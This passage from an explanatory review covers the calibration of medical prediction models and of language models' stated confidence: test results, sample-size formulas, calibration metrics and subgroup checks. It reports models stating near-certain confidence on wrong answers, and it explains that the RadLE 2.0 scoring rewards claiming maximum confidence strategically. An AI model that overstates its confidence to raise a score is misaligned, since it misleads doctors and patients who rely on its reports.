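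GPT-5 was close to calibrated on the normal questions, with an ECE of 0.04. It chose the "insufficient information" option less often than GPT-4o did, but it made fewer than half as many highly confident errors, and its confidence fell by 12 percentage points when the right answer was missing.

The removal test is somewhat unfair. The questions still contained all the clinical details, so "insufficient information" was often untrue, and a model could reasonably pick the closest remaining option, though not with 97% confidence.

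Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that details might be missing. The models remained just as confident, and the researchers criticize them for this. But the warnings removed no information and accuracy hardly changed, so lower confidence would have worsened the calibration of GPT-5, which was already slightly underconfident.

Token probabilities did not reliably fix the overconfidence. After the correct option was removed, GPT-4o's average token probability for its chosen answer was 88%, slightly above its stated confidence. Llama 3's stated confidence was 97%, but its average token probability was 28%, barely above the 25% expected if all four options were equally likely. OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities for GPT-5.

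Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, also used multiple-choice medical questions. They found that adding an explicit option to abstain made models abstain more safely, and that this helped far more than altering the questions. Using larger models or more elaborate prompts helped little. A developer who wants a model to leave some cases to a doctor should therefore offer that option explicitly, although the removal test shows that models often don't choose it.

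### Agreement across repeated answers

Earlier work found that agreement could indicate how uncertain a model's answers are, but Gao and colleagues point out that this work used question-answering tasks instead of patient records. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared agreement with stated confidence on 94 quiz cases with images and five answer options each, running each case 20 times per model.

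The researchers also tested a combined score, which multiplies the share of answers naming a diagnosis by the average confidence stated for it. They then chose the diagnosis with the highest score. If 12 of 20 answers name a diagnosis with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 48%. The AUROC in the table measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
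|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answer | 74% | 67% | 49% |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.208 | 0.176 | 0.340 |
| ECE, agreement | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.304 |
| ECE, combined score | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| AUROC, agreement | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, combined score | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

All three models date from the second half of 2025. A fourth, GPT-4o from 2024, had the worst calibration by every measure.

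For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement among repeated answers predicted correctness much better than stated confidence, which barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Agreement had no clear advantage for the other two models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's most frequent answer was right in only 55% of cases, so its high agreement must often have come from repeating the same mistake.

The combined score had the lowest ECE of the three measures for each model, partly because it multiplies two numbers that are at most 1, so it is never higher than either. The lower score improves calibration if a model is overconfident, but would worsen it if the model were underconfident. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only 94 cases. For GPT-5, the 95% confidence interval for the combined score's ECE runs from 0.074 to 0.211, which includes the ECEs of the other two measures.

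A model can be calibrated on one task and not on another. GPT-5's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 on the entrance-exam questions and 0.176 on the ultrasound cases, where it was right less often. A hospital can't assume that calibration measured on exam questions will hold for its own patients.

Asking a model for repeated answers may not always be worthwhile. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent, Decision2Care, that orders tests before making a diagnosis. A single probability requested at the end of one work-up separated right from wrong diagnoses about as well as a comparison method called ConsistencyDx. In 546 hospital admissions, the agent kept a wrong diagnosis with at least 70% confidence only four times. In one of these cases, the patient had gallstone pancreatitis and the agent had not ordered a pancreatic enzyme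 test. Adding the missing result lowered its confidence to 62% but did not change the diagnosis.

### Risk estimates from hospital records

Gao and colleagues had two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, estimate how likely a patient was to have a particular disease, which is the question that matters most for calibration in a clinic. They gave the models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients as text. Doctors who reviewed the charts had found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an arrhythmia in 16% and heart failure in 11%.

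Neither stated probabilities nor token probabilities ranked the patients better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50, respectively. The token probabilities fell between 32.3% and 33.7% for every disease and patient.

This near-constant output explains why calibration was worse for the less common conditions. A model that gives every patient a risk of 33% is wrong by about 10 percentage points for sepsis, 17 for arrhythmia and 22 for heart failure. These errors are close to the expected calibration errors that Gao and colleagues report (0.07, 0.18 to 0.21 and 0.21 to 0.25). For a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000, the same output would be 330 times the actual risk.

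Stated probabilities were even less stable. One model's stated probabilities for heart failure had an ECE of 0.77. The event fraction was 11%, so an error that large requires an average stated risk of at least 66%. When the prompt also gave the patient's sex, the ECE fell to 0.01, so the average stated risk was between 10% and 12%. Adding the patient's sex therefore moved the average by more than 50 percentage points, although it should change the risk of heart failure only modestly. The low ECE doesn't show that the model is good either, since stating 11% for every patient would do just as well.

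The language models were more useful as a source of features. Gao and colleagues trained an XGBoost classifier on the numbers that each model computes internally while processing a record. For sepsis, it ranked patients almost as well as a classifier trained directly on the hospital data. Both classifiers learned from patients with known diagnoses, so their probabilities could reflect how common each disease was in that hospital. But this training requires diagnosed cases, and a rare disease has few of them.

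The two models are small or old by current standards, and the result may not hold for newer ones. *Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions* (Gu, Wyss and colleagues, 2026) reports that calibration has improved as models have developed. It also reports that implicit confidence, which is derived from a model's output rather than by asking the model for it, is at least as well calibrated as stated confidence.

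### Training changes the stated number

Training strongly affects the confidence a model states. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) examines two small medical models that answer questions about images, based on Qwen3VL-2B and MedGemma1.5-4B. After reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers, one stated 100% confidence for 1,060 of 1,061 examples and the other for all 1,061. A reward based only on correctness does not penalize a model for stating high confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

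Developers can also reward calibration, as *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) does with ConRad, a method for training a model that writes radiology reports. Before training, 43% of statements with a confidence rating of 6 or more were correct, as were 45% of those rated 10, the top rating. After training, these figures were 47% and 64%. The ratings therefore became useful for choosing which statements a radiologist should check. But the trained model gave only 53 statements the top rating, and more than a third of them were wrong.

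### Tests of models released in 2026

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests models on difficult radiology cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) introduced the first version, with 50 cases. GPT-5 scored 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for radiologists. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. They call the collection "spectrum biased" because they selected complex cases instead of a typical sample of patients.

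RadLE 2.0 adds confidence ratings and includes models from 2026. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models on 200 cases, ahead of a full scientific paper the lab has announced. Models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A right answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

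Radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, but it scored lower than Claude Fable 5. Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at leaving uncertain cases to a human. Open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

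However, a model can score well on RadLE 2.0 without being well calibrated. If a correct answer gains as many points as a wrong answer loses at every confidence level, the best strategy is to claim maximum confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". A model that is 55% sure would raise its expected score by claiming to be certain. The score therefore rewards a model for recognizing whether its answer is more likely right than wrong. That is useful for deciding when to involve a doctor, but the score is a poor measure of whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

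### Accuracy on rare diseases

Studies of rare diseases have mostly measured whether the right diagnosis appears somewhere in a list. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) used the admission records of 158 patients with nine rare blood diseases at a Chinese hospital. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 each listed the ten most likely diagnoses, five times per patient. The best, o1-preview, included the right diagnosis in 70.3% of cases.

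Accuracy varied widely by disease. All the models did poorly on four of the nine, including Castleman disease and AL amyloidosis, and did best on acquired hemophilia. The records of patients with the four difficult diseases contained fewer diagnostic keywords. These diseases also had fewer publications than the others, except acquired hemophilia, so the amount of text about a disease doesn't fully explain performance.

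The study measured how closely the five lists agreed, and the more accurate models' lists generally agreed less. GPT-4o's lists agreed the least and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's the most, although both models ranked in the middle for accuracy. A doctor therefore shouldn't prefer one model to another because its answers are more consistent, though agreement could still help show which of a single model's answers to trust.

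In a second part of the study, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases each, before and after seeing o1's list of suggested diagnoses. The suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians often did not improve, and some did worse than before. A reliable warning that the list might be wrong would have been most useful in those cases.

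In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found lower accuracy in records from an American hospital. They searched the notes of 1,000 patients for rare diseases and confirmed that 145 patients had at least one. They then gave five open-weight models a list of each patient's symptoms and findings, about 128 on average, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked a correct disease first for 19% of patients and included one in its top ten for 35%. The lists came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so the task may have been easier than diagnosing a newly admitted patient.

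Neither study compared stated confidence with accuracy. The confidence results described earlier come from general medical questions, imaging cases and common hospital conditions, and do not separate rare diagnoses from common ones. They give reason to distrust a stated confidence of 90% in a rare disease diagnosis, but they can't show whether it is less reliable than the same figure for pneumonia.

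### What a collection of rare cases leaves out

Measuring confidence on these collections would not be enough to establish calibration, because every patient in them has a rare disease. The blood-disease study included 8 to 20 patients with each disease, so each disease made up 5% to 13% of the collection, however rare it is. In MIMIC-RD, the prompt reveals that the patient has a rare disease.

The effect is large even in MIMIC-RD, whose patients came from a general hospital sample. Llama 3.3's first suggestion was right for 28 of the 145 patients with rare diseases, or 19%. Using the same prompt for all 1,000 patients in the sample would require the model to name a rare disease for each of them. Assuming that the other 855 had none, its first suggestion would be right for 2.8% of the 1,000.

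A model that can also name common diseases could have the same problem. Suppose that in a collection of rare cases, it diagnoses disease X in ten patients with 80% confidence, and eight of them have it, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated there. A clinic sees the same ten patients along with 1,000 who have a common condition with similar symptoms, and the model mistakes 5% of those for disease X, again with 80% confidence. It then diagnoses X in 60 patients, of whom only eight, or 13%, have it. Testing the model on the collection could not reveal the 50 additional false alarms because the collection included nobody with the common condition.

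Even when the disease's true prevalence is known, correcting for class balancing requires a representative sample of non-cases. A collection of rare disease cases has no such sample, so it can't be used to measure how often the model mistakes an ordinary patient for a rare case.

To measure that, researchers need consecutive patients from the clinic where doctors will use the model, including the many with common diseases. Even then, they could rarely check one disease at a time. The 145 patients in MIMIC-RD had 192 confirmed diagnoses of 120 different rare diseases, so a typical disease occurred only once or twice per 1,000 patients. Researchers would have to pool all the rare diagnoses that a model makes with, say, 80% confidence, and errors for different diseases could cancel out, as in Gupta and Ramdas's example.

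## Measuring calibration when there are few events

In external validation, researchers apply a finished model to patients whose data were not used to build it and compare the predicted risks with the patients' actual outcomes. When the condition is rare, even a large validation study may include few cases, which limits how precisely researchers can measure calibration.

### Population, outcome and number of events

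The study should include the patients for whom doctors would use the model, such as everyone referred to a clinic in a given year. Before looking at the predictions, the researchers should decide what counts as the outcome, how doctors will confirm it and how long to follow each patient. If doctors already act on the model's predictions, they may prevent some of the predicted events, which would make accurate high-risk predictions look too high.

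Researchers should validate the predicted risk that doctors see. The online calculator for OxMIS, a model of suicide risk in people with severe mental illness, treats any predicted risk above 5% as 5%. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* therefore also evaluated the model with this cap.

The next step is to count events, but the same event can enter the data several times. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death* (Chen, Zhang-James and colleagues, 2020) analysed 541,300 visits to psychiatric care in Sweden by 126,205 patients. In the test set, 4,007 visits preceded a suicide attempt or death within 90 days. If a patient made three visits in the month before an attempt, that attempt is counted three times. The number of independent events is therefore smaller than 4,007, and a standard error that treats all 4,007 as independent would be too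 small. Bootstrapping whole patients instead of single visits avoids this problem.

### The O:E ratio, intercept and slope

Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give the standard error of the O:E ratio on the logarithmic scale:

SE of ln(O:E) ≈ √((1 − event fraction) / number of events)

For a rare condition, the standard error of the logarithm of the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is about 1/√events. To get a 95% confidence interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the ratio by exp(1.96/√events). If the ratio is 1, the interval runs from 0.82 to 1.22 with 100 events and from 0.54 to 1.86 with 10. So with 10 events, a model with a ratio of 1 could still be predicting almost twice as many cases as occur.

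The calibration slope and intercept come from two logistic regressions, which De Cock Campo (2023), in *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, sets out. The first estimates the slope b:

logit(probability of the outcome) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The second fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only a constant, which is the calibration intercept:

logit(probability of the outcome) = intercept + logit(predicted risk)

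The constant a in the first regression differs from the calibration intercept, although some studies report it as the intercept. Riley and colleagues give an example in which the slope is 0.8 and a is −0.6, yet the model predicts the right number of events. A reader who took −0.6 for the calibration intercept would wrongly conclude that the model overpredicts. Predictions of exactly 0% or 100% have no logit, so the analyst has to replace them with slightly less extreme values, and the choice of values can affect the slope.

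The precision of the slope depends on the number of events and on how widely the predictions spread. For a rare outcome and a well-calibrated model, the formula that Riley and colleagues use simplifies to roughly

SE of slope ≈ 1 / (s × √events)

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds among the cases. If a model gives everyone nearly the same risk, the data contain little information about whether its spread is right.

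The table shows the expected intervals for a model with perfect O:E and slope. The last column is scaled from a calculation by Riley and colleagues for a heart valve failure model, in which s is about 1.6.

| Events | Patients needed if 1% have the condition | Patients needed if 0.1% have it | Interval for O:E | Interval for slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.54–1.86 | 0.58–1.42 |
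| 25 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 0.68–1.48 | 0.73–1.27 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.76–1.32 | 0.81–1.19 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.82–1.22 | 0.87–1.13 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 0.87–1.15 | 0.91–1.09 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.93–1.07 |

The slope column is optimistic for most models, because the heart valve model's predictions are unusually spread out. In simulations from *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021), a model for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) had a slope interval 0.46 wide with 100 events, from about 0.77 to 1.23. When the predicted log-odds had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

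### How many events a validation study needs

A common rule of thumb is to validate a model on data with at least 100 events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Snell and colleagues found that 100 events are often too few to assess calibration, although they can be enough for the c-index.

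Riley and colleagues replace the rule with a calculation for each model. The researchers specify the expected event fraction, the distribution of the predicted log-odds, the expected performance and the widest confidence interval they would accept. The method then gives a sample size for each measure, and the study needs the largest of them. The heart valve model, which predicts a failure that 1.8% of patients experience, requires:

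| Measure | Target 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 0.62–1.62 | 909 | 16 |
| c-index | 0.75–0.85 | 4,252 | 77 |
| Net benefit at an 8% threshold, as a share of its maximum | 0.24–0.44 | 6,443 | 116 |
| Calibration slope | 0.9–1.1 | 9,835 | 177 |

The O:E ratio requires a relatively small sample because the target interval is wide. Riley and colleagues argue that an O:E ratio of 1.62 would mean an observed risk of 2.9% instead of 1.8%, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points. But there would also be 62% more failures than the model predicts, which matters to a hospital planning treatment for them. Narrowing the interval to about 0.9 to 1.1 would require about 21,000 patients and 378 events.

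The required sample size also depends on the assumed distribution of predictions. When Riley and colleagues replaced the skewed distribution with a normal one that looked similar on a graph, the number of patients needed to estimate the calibration slope fell from 9,835 to 4,555. The normal distribution was wider and implied an event fraction of 5% instead of 1.8%. Researchers can catch this mistake by simulating outcomes from the assumed predictions and comparing the resulting event fraction with the expected one.

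Snell and colleagues find the sample size by simulation instead. They generate predicted log-odds for a candidate number of patients, draw outcomes from the corresponding risks, calculate each measure and its interval, and repeat this several hundred times. If the intervals are too wide on average, they try a larger sample. For the thrombosis model, they arrived at 2,430 patients, compared with 2,407 from the formula. The formula is quicker, but simulation also works for measures that have no formula, including the calibration of the highest predictions.

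All these numbers are minimums, because the O:E ratio and slope establish only weak calibration. To check whether a sample is large enough for a calibration curve, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) recommends simulating 100 or more datasets from a perfectly calibrated model and drawing all their curves on one plot. If the curves differ too much near a treatment threshold, the study needs more patients. The paper's example is a model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. With 100 events, the curves differed by 20 to 25 percentage points across most predicted risks. With 408 events, they still differed by 5 to 15 points.

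Researchers who already have a dataset can run the calculation in reverse to find out how precise its estimates will be. For a rare condition, they may need to combine data from several hospitals before a validation is worthwhile.

### The smoothed curve and its summaries

A calibration curve estimates the observed frequency at each predicted risk. *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2013) recommends loess, which fits a small regression around each predicted risk and gives more weight to patients with similar predictions. In the paper's simulations, calibration problems were easier to see with larger samples and more common outcomes.

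By default, loess estimates each point on a calibration curve from the nearest 75% of patients. When nearly everyone has a low predicted risk, the window around a prediction of 60% stretches almost to zero, so the curve can smooth over an error that affects only the highest predictions. Plotting on the log-odds scale spreads out the low predictions, and a histogram under the curve shows how few patients have high ones.

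Several measures summarize the vertical gap between this curve and the diagonal line of perfect calibration. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, define the ICI as the average absolute gap across all patients. E50 is the median gap, E90 is the gap that 90% of patients do not exceed, and Emax is the largest gap anywhere on the curve. The ECE resembles the ICI but uses bins instead of a curve:

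ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |average predicted risk − observed frequency|

The ICI and Emax can rank models in opposite orders. Austin and Steyerberg used 6,932 patients to test four models that predicted death within 30 days of admission for a heart attack. A logistic regression had an ICI of 0.014 and an Emax of 0.238, while a random forest had an ICI of 0.027 and an Emax of 0.066. The regression's predictions were closer to the observed risk for most patients but apparently far off for a few.

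The Emax is hard to estimate, however. Its 95% interval for the regression ran from 0.083 to 0.452, and a slightly different smoothing function lowered the estimate from 0.238 to 0.158, while the ICI barely changed. Austin and Steyerberg argue that poor calibration in a range with few patients should not disqualify a model that is well calibrated for most of them. For a rare condition, though, the few patients with high predictions are often the only ones whose treatment the model changes. When errors in the high-risk range matter most, Austin and Steyerberg suggest calculating the same measures within that range. Among patients with a predicted risk above 10%, the regression's ICI was 0.026, nearly twice its overall value.

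A single calibration curve can also average over differences between hospitals. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, studied the ovarian tumour model ADNEX in 2,489 patients. The proportion of tumours that were malignant ranged from 16% to 72% across hospitals. Their methods estimate a curve for each hospital and a range in which a new hospital's curve should lie. If each hospital has only one or two cases, its curve will mostly reflect the other hospitals' data.

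### A small average error that hides harm

Suppose a model predicts a 0.5% risk for 9,900 of 10,000 patients, and this is correct, with about 50 of them having the condition. It predicts a 60% risk for the other 100, but only 20 have it. The error is 40 percentage points for 1% of the patients and zero for everyone else, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.004. This average error of 0.4 percentage points looks excellent, even though the model overestimates risk by 40 points in the high-risk group.

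Now suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. They treat the 100 patients, of whom 20 are true positives and 80 are false positives. At this threshold each false positive has a weight of 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, so the net benefit is

(20 − 80 × 3/7) / 10,000 = −0.0014

Using the model is therefore worse than treating nobody. A calibrated model would predict a 20% risk for these patients, and doctors would leave them untreated.

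Other summaries of the same predictions range from perfect to alarming:

| Measure | Value | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.004 | 0 |
| E90 | 0 | 0 |
| Emax | 0.40 | 0 |
| O:E ratio | 0.63 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.66 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.69 | 1 |

The O:E ratio shows a problem here, but it would not if the model also underestimated low risks. If 0.9% rather than 0.5% of the 9,900 patients had the condition, the O:E ratio would be 1.00 and the treatment decisions would be just as harmful. The estimated calibration index, which averages the squared gap and runs from 0 to 100, would be 0.16 in the original example. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* warns that even models with a low index, such as 1.67, can be poorly calibrated.

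The remedy is to check the high-risk tail separately. Researchers should define it before they look at the outcomes, preferably as all patients above the treatment threshold. They then compare the average predicted risk in this group with the observed frequency and its confidence interval. In the example, the average prediction is 60% and the observed frequency is 20%, with an interval from 13% to 29%. Treating a group has a negative net benefit when the share of its members with the condition is below the threshold. The whole interval lies below the 30% threshold, so chance is unlikely to explain the harm.

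A hundred patients in the high-risk tail are enough to detect a large calibration error but not a moderate one. Estimating a frequency of 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 patients. If the tail contains 1% of all patients, the study needs about 25,000 patients in total. With only 30 patients in the tail and no cases among them, the true frequency could still be about 10%.

Published results often contain only half of this comparison. In the study by Chen and colleagues, about 540 visits made up the 0.5% with the highest predicted risks, and 74% of them were followed by a suicide attempt or death within 90 days. That percentage is the observed frequency, and checking calibration also requires the average predicted risk for the same visits.

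### How bins change the ECE

The ECE depends on how the analyst forms the bins. Wide bins let errors cancel. Suppose half the patients have a predicted risk of 0.2% and a true risk of 0.7%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 2% and a true risk of 1.5%. With ten bins of equal width, both halves fall into the bin from 0% to 10%. Its average predicted risk and its observed frequency are both 1.1%, so the ECE is zero.

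Bins with equal numbers of patients separate low risks better but can group the few high predictions with many low ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the top tenth would include the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 60% and 900 with a predicted risk of 0.5%. The calibration plot would show a predicted risk of 6.5% and an observed frequency of 2.5% for this bin. The ECE would still be 0.004, but the plot would not show that the model had given some patients a risk of 60%.

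Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. The observed frequency in a small bin differs from the predicted risk by chance, and the ECE counts every difference as an error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 10,000 patients risks very close to 1%. Its true calibration error is zero, but its expected ECE is 0.0025 with 10 equal-sized bins, 0.007 with 100 bins and 0.018 with 1,000, which is almost twice the event fraction.

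Some analysts use bins because smoothing is slow in very large datasets. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* replaced the ICI with an average over 100 bins, which does little harm if every bin has plenty of deaths. In smaller studies, the ICI has a similar upward bias. Austin and Steyerberg found that the ICI was above zero even for correctly specified models and fell as the sample grew.

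Analysts can simulate outcomes from the model's predicted risks many times and calculate the ECE each time. This shows the range of ECEs a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same patients and bins. Only an observed ECE well above that range is evidence of miscalibration, and when events are few, an ECE within the range is only weak evidence of good calibration.

### Why a Brier score near zero says little

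The Brier score averages the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (1 for a case, 0 for anyone else). If a fraction p of patients have the condition, a model that gives everyone a risk of p has a Brier score of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when half the patients have the condition, 0.0099 when 1% have it and about 0.001 when 1 in 1,000 has it. A score close to zero may therefore mean only that the condition is rare.

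Chen and colleagues describe the Brier score as equal to 0 under perfect calibration and read their low scores as a sign of good calibration. But a perfectly calibrated model scores 0 only if it predicts every outcome with certainty. The fair comparison is with p(1 − p) in their test set of 108,276 visits:

| Outcome | Visits followed by an event | Event fraction | p(1 − p) | Model's Brier score | Improvement |
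|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt or death within 90 days | 4,007 | 3.7% | 0.036 | 0.028 | about 21% |
| Suicide attempt or death within 30 days | 1,911 | 1.8% | 0.017 | 0.015 | about 14% |

The 30-day model has the lower Brier score but improves less on a constant prediction. That improvement doesn't measure calibration alone, because the Brier score also rewards discrimination. Both models ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89. The study's calibration plots are better evidence of calibration, and Chen and colleagues describe them as showing high agreement.

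In the example with 100 patients at 60%, the Brier score is 0.0081. Predicting the event fraction of 0.7% for every patient would give a score of 0.0069, so the model is worse than a constant prediction even though its score is close to zero. Correcting the 100 predictions to 20% would lower the score only to 0.0065.

The Brier score is still useful for comparing models on the same patients. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if the correct probabilities give the best expected value. The Brier score is proper, so exaggerating risks can't improve a model's expected score. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, is not proper.

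### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test usually sorts patients into ten groups by predicted risk and combines the differences between observed and expected cases into one statistic. A small p-value is evidence of miscalibration. With few events the test will miss serious errors, yet many studies treat a large p-value as evidence of good calibration.

Suppose researchers validate the model from the example on 1,000 patients instead of 10,000. Ten of them have a predicted risk of 60%, and two of those ten have the condition. In new data, the statistic averages about 10 for a calibrated model and must exceed 18.3 for significance at the 5% level. The error in the top group adds about 2.7, so the model would usually pass. With 10,000 patients, the same error adds about 27 and the model would fail. In the smaller study, the expected number of cases in each of the other nine groups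 is also only 0.5, too few for the test's p-value to be reliable.

In a large study, the test can reject a model whose errors are small. Austin and Steyerberg obtained a p-value of 0.0035 for the regression with an ICI of 0.014. The test doesn't show how large the error is or where it lies, and its result also depends on the number of groups and how the analyst forms them.

*Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure*, a recent study, cites the test as support, with p-values of 0.68 in the training patients and 0.52 in the validation patients. But its calibration curve for the validation patients was off by as much as 11 percentage points. The study also reports a slope of exactly 1.000 and an intercept of 0.000 in those patients. A logistic regression always achieves these values on the data used to fit it, so the analysts probably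 refitted the model to the validation patients before checking it.

### Missed and unverified diagnoses

All these measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If records miss some cases and include some false ones, the frequency a researcher observes is

recorded frequency = sensitivity × true risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk)

Here sensitivity and specificity describe the records instead of a diagnostic test. The table applies the formula to a model whose predictions are all correct:

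| Predicted risk (correct) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded frequency if records miss 30% of cases | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% | 35% |
| Recorded frequency if 0.5% of unaffected patients also have a false diagnosis | 0.57% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 35% |

Missed cases alone make a correct model appear to overpredict at every level of risk, with an O:E ratio of 0.7. False diagnoses matter most at low risks, where unaffected patients far outnumber cases. Together, the two errors make high predicted risks look too high and low ones look too low, as in an overfitted model.

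Both errors are possible in the Swedish suicide data. Chen and colleagues counted self-harm only if the patient made an unplanned visit, because planned visits were likely to be follow-up appointments. This rule could exclude real attempts. The diagnostic codes also don't distinguish suicidal from nonsuicidal self-harm, so some recorded events were not suicide attempts. They cite a review of the Swedish inpatient register in which 95% of recorded injuries were genuine. That figure suggests few false records of injury, but it doesn't show how many attempts the register missed.

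The distortion is harder to correct when the chance of a diagnosis depends on the predicted risk. Suppose a model correctly gives 9,900 patients a 1% risk of a genetic disease and 100 patients a 20% risk. Doctors test all 100 high-risk patients and find 20 cases, but they test only a tenth of the others, chosen without regard to symptoms, and find 10 of that group's 99 cases. If researchers count untested patients as unaffected, the recorded frequency in the low-risk group is 0.1%, and the model appears to overstate that group's risk tenfold. Lowering the model's predictions to match would make doctors even less likely to test these patients.

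Leaving out the untested patients gives the right frequency only if doctors chose at random whom to test, as in this example. Doctors tend to test patients with suggestive symptoms, so the frequency among tested patients is usually too high. It is better to test everyone in the high-risk group and a random sample of the rest, then weight each sampled patient by the number of patients they represent. The 10 cases found in a random tenth of the low-risk group would then represent about 100 cases in the whole group. But the estimate would still rest on 10 cases, so the true number could plausibly be from about 54 to 186.

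## Measuring and correcting calibration in subgroups

A model can predict the right number of cases overall and still be wrong for every group of patients. Suppose a model predicts a 1% risk for each of 10,000 people, or 100 cases in total. In one group of 5,000, 0.5% have the condition (25 cases), and in the other 5,000, 1.5% do (75 cases). The overall O:E ratio is 1.00, but it is 0.5 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The ECE is also zero, because it groups patients only by predicted risk, which is the same for everyone here.

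Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, looked for subgroup errors that overall calibration hides. In synthetic data based on an American algorithm that selects patients for extra care, they found no detectable error overall, but the model predicted too little illness in the sickest third of the data and too much elsewhere. In an exploratory analysis of APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate in a low-risk group containing half of the stays.

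### Checking each group

Researchers should name the groups before they look at the results, because if they check enough groups, some will always look miscalibrated. They then count the events in each group and report its O:E ratio, calibration intercept and slope with confidence intervals.

Some groups are too small to test. Modenesi and colleagues test a group's calibration only if the group has at least 100 patients, with at least 10 events and 10 non-events expected from the model's predictions. They report other groups as "untested" and never merge them to reach these minimums. The rule uses expected events, so the outcomes can't influence which groups qualify. If the average predicted risk is 1%, a group needs 1,000 patients to qualify, and at 0.1% it needs 10,000.

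Meeting this rule doesn't guarantee precise estimates. In the example with 5,000 patients per group, the 95% intervals for the O:E ratios are 0.34 to 0.74 and 1.20 to 1.88, so both errors are clear. With 1,000 patients per group and the same risks, there would be 5 and 15 cases, and the intervals would be 0.21 to 1.20 and 0.90 to 2.49. Both include 1, the value for perfect calibration. Comparing the groups directly is more sensitive here, since the second group's ratio is three times the first's, with an interval of 1.1 to 8.3 that excludes 1.

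Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model is perfectly calibrated in 20 separate groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes an O:E ratio of 1. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 groups gets a 99.75% interval. For a group with 25 events and a ratio of 1, this widens the interval from 0.68–1.48 to 0.55–1.83. Modenesi and colleagues instead calculate intervals that hold for all groups at once and allow for similarities between patients in the same hospital.

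Errors can also cancel out within a demographic group. *Peeking into a black box* warns that this can happen in its own plots of each group's average predicted and observed risks.

### What three events can show

Suppose a group has 300 patients and 3 of them have the condition. The observed frequency is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the model predicted 1% for everyone, it might be overstating their risk fivefold or understating it almost threefold. Three events are also far too few to estimate a calibration slope.

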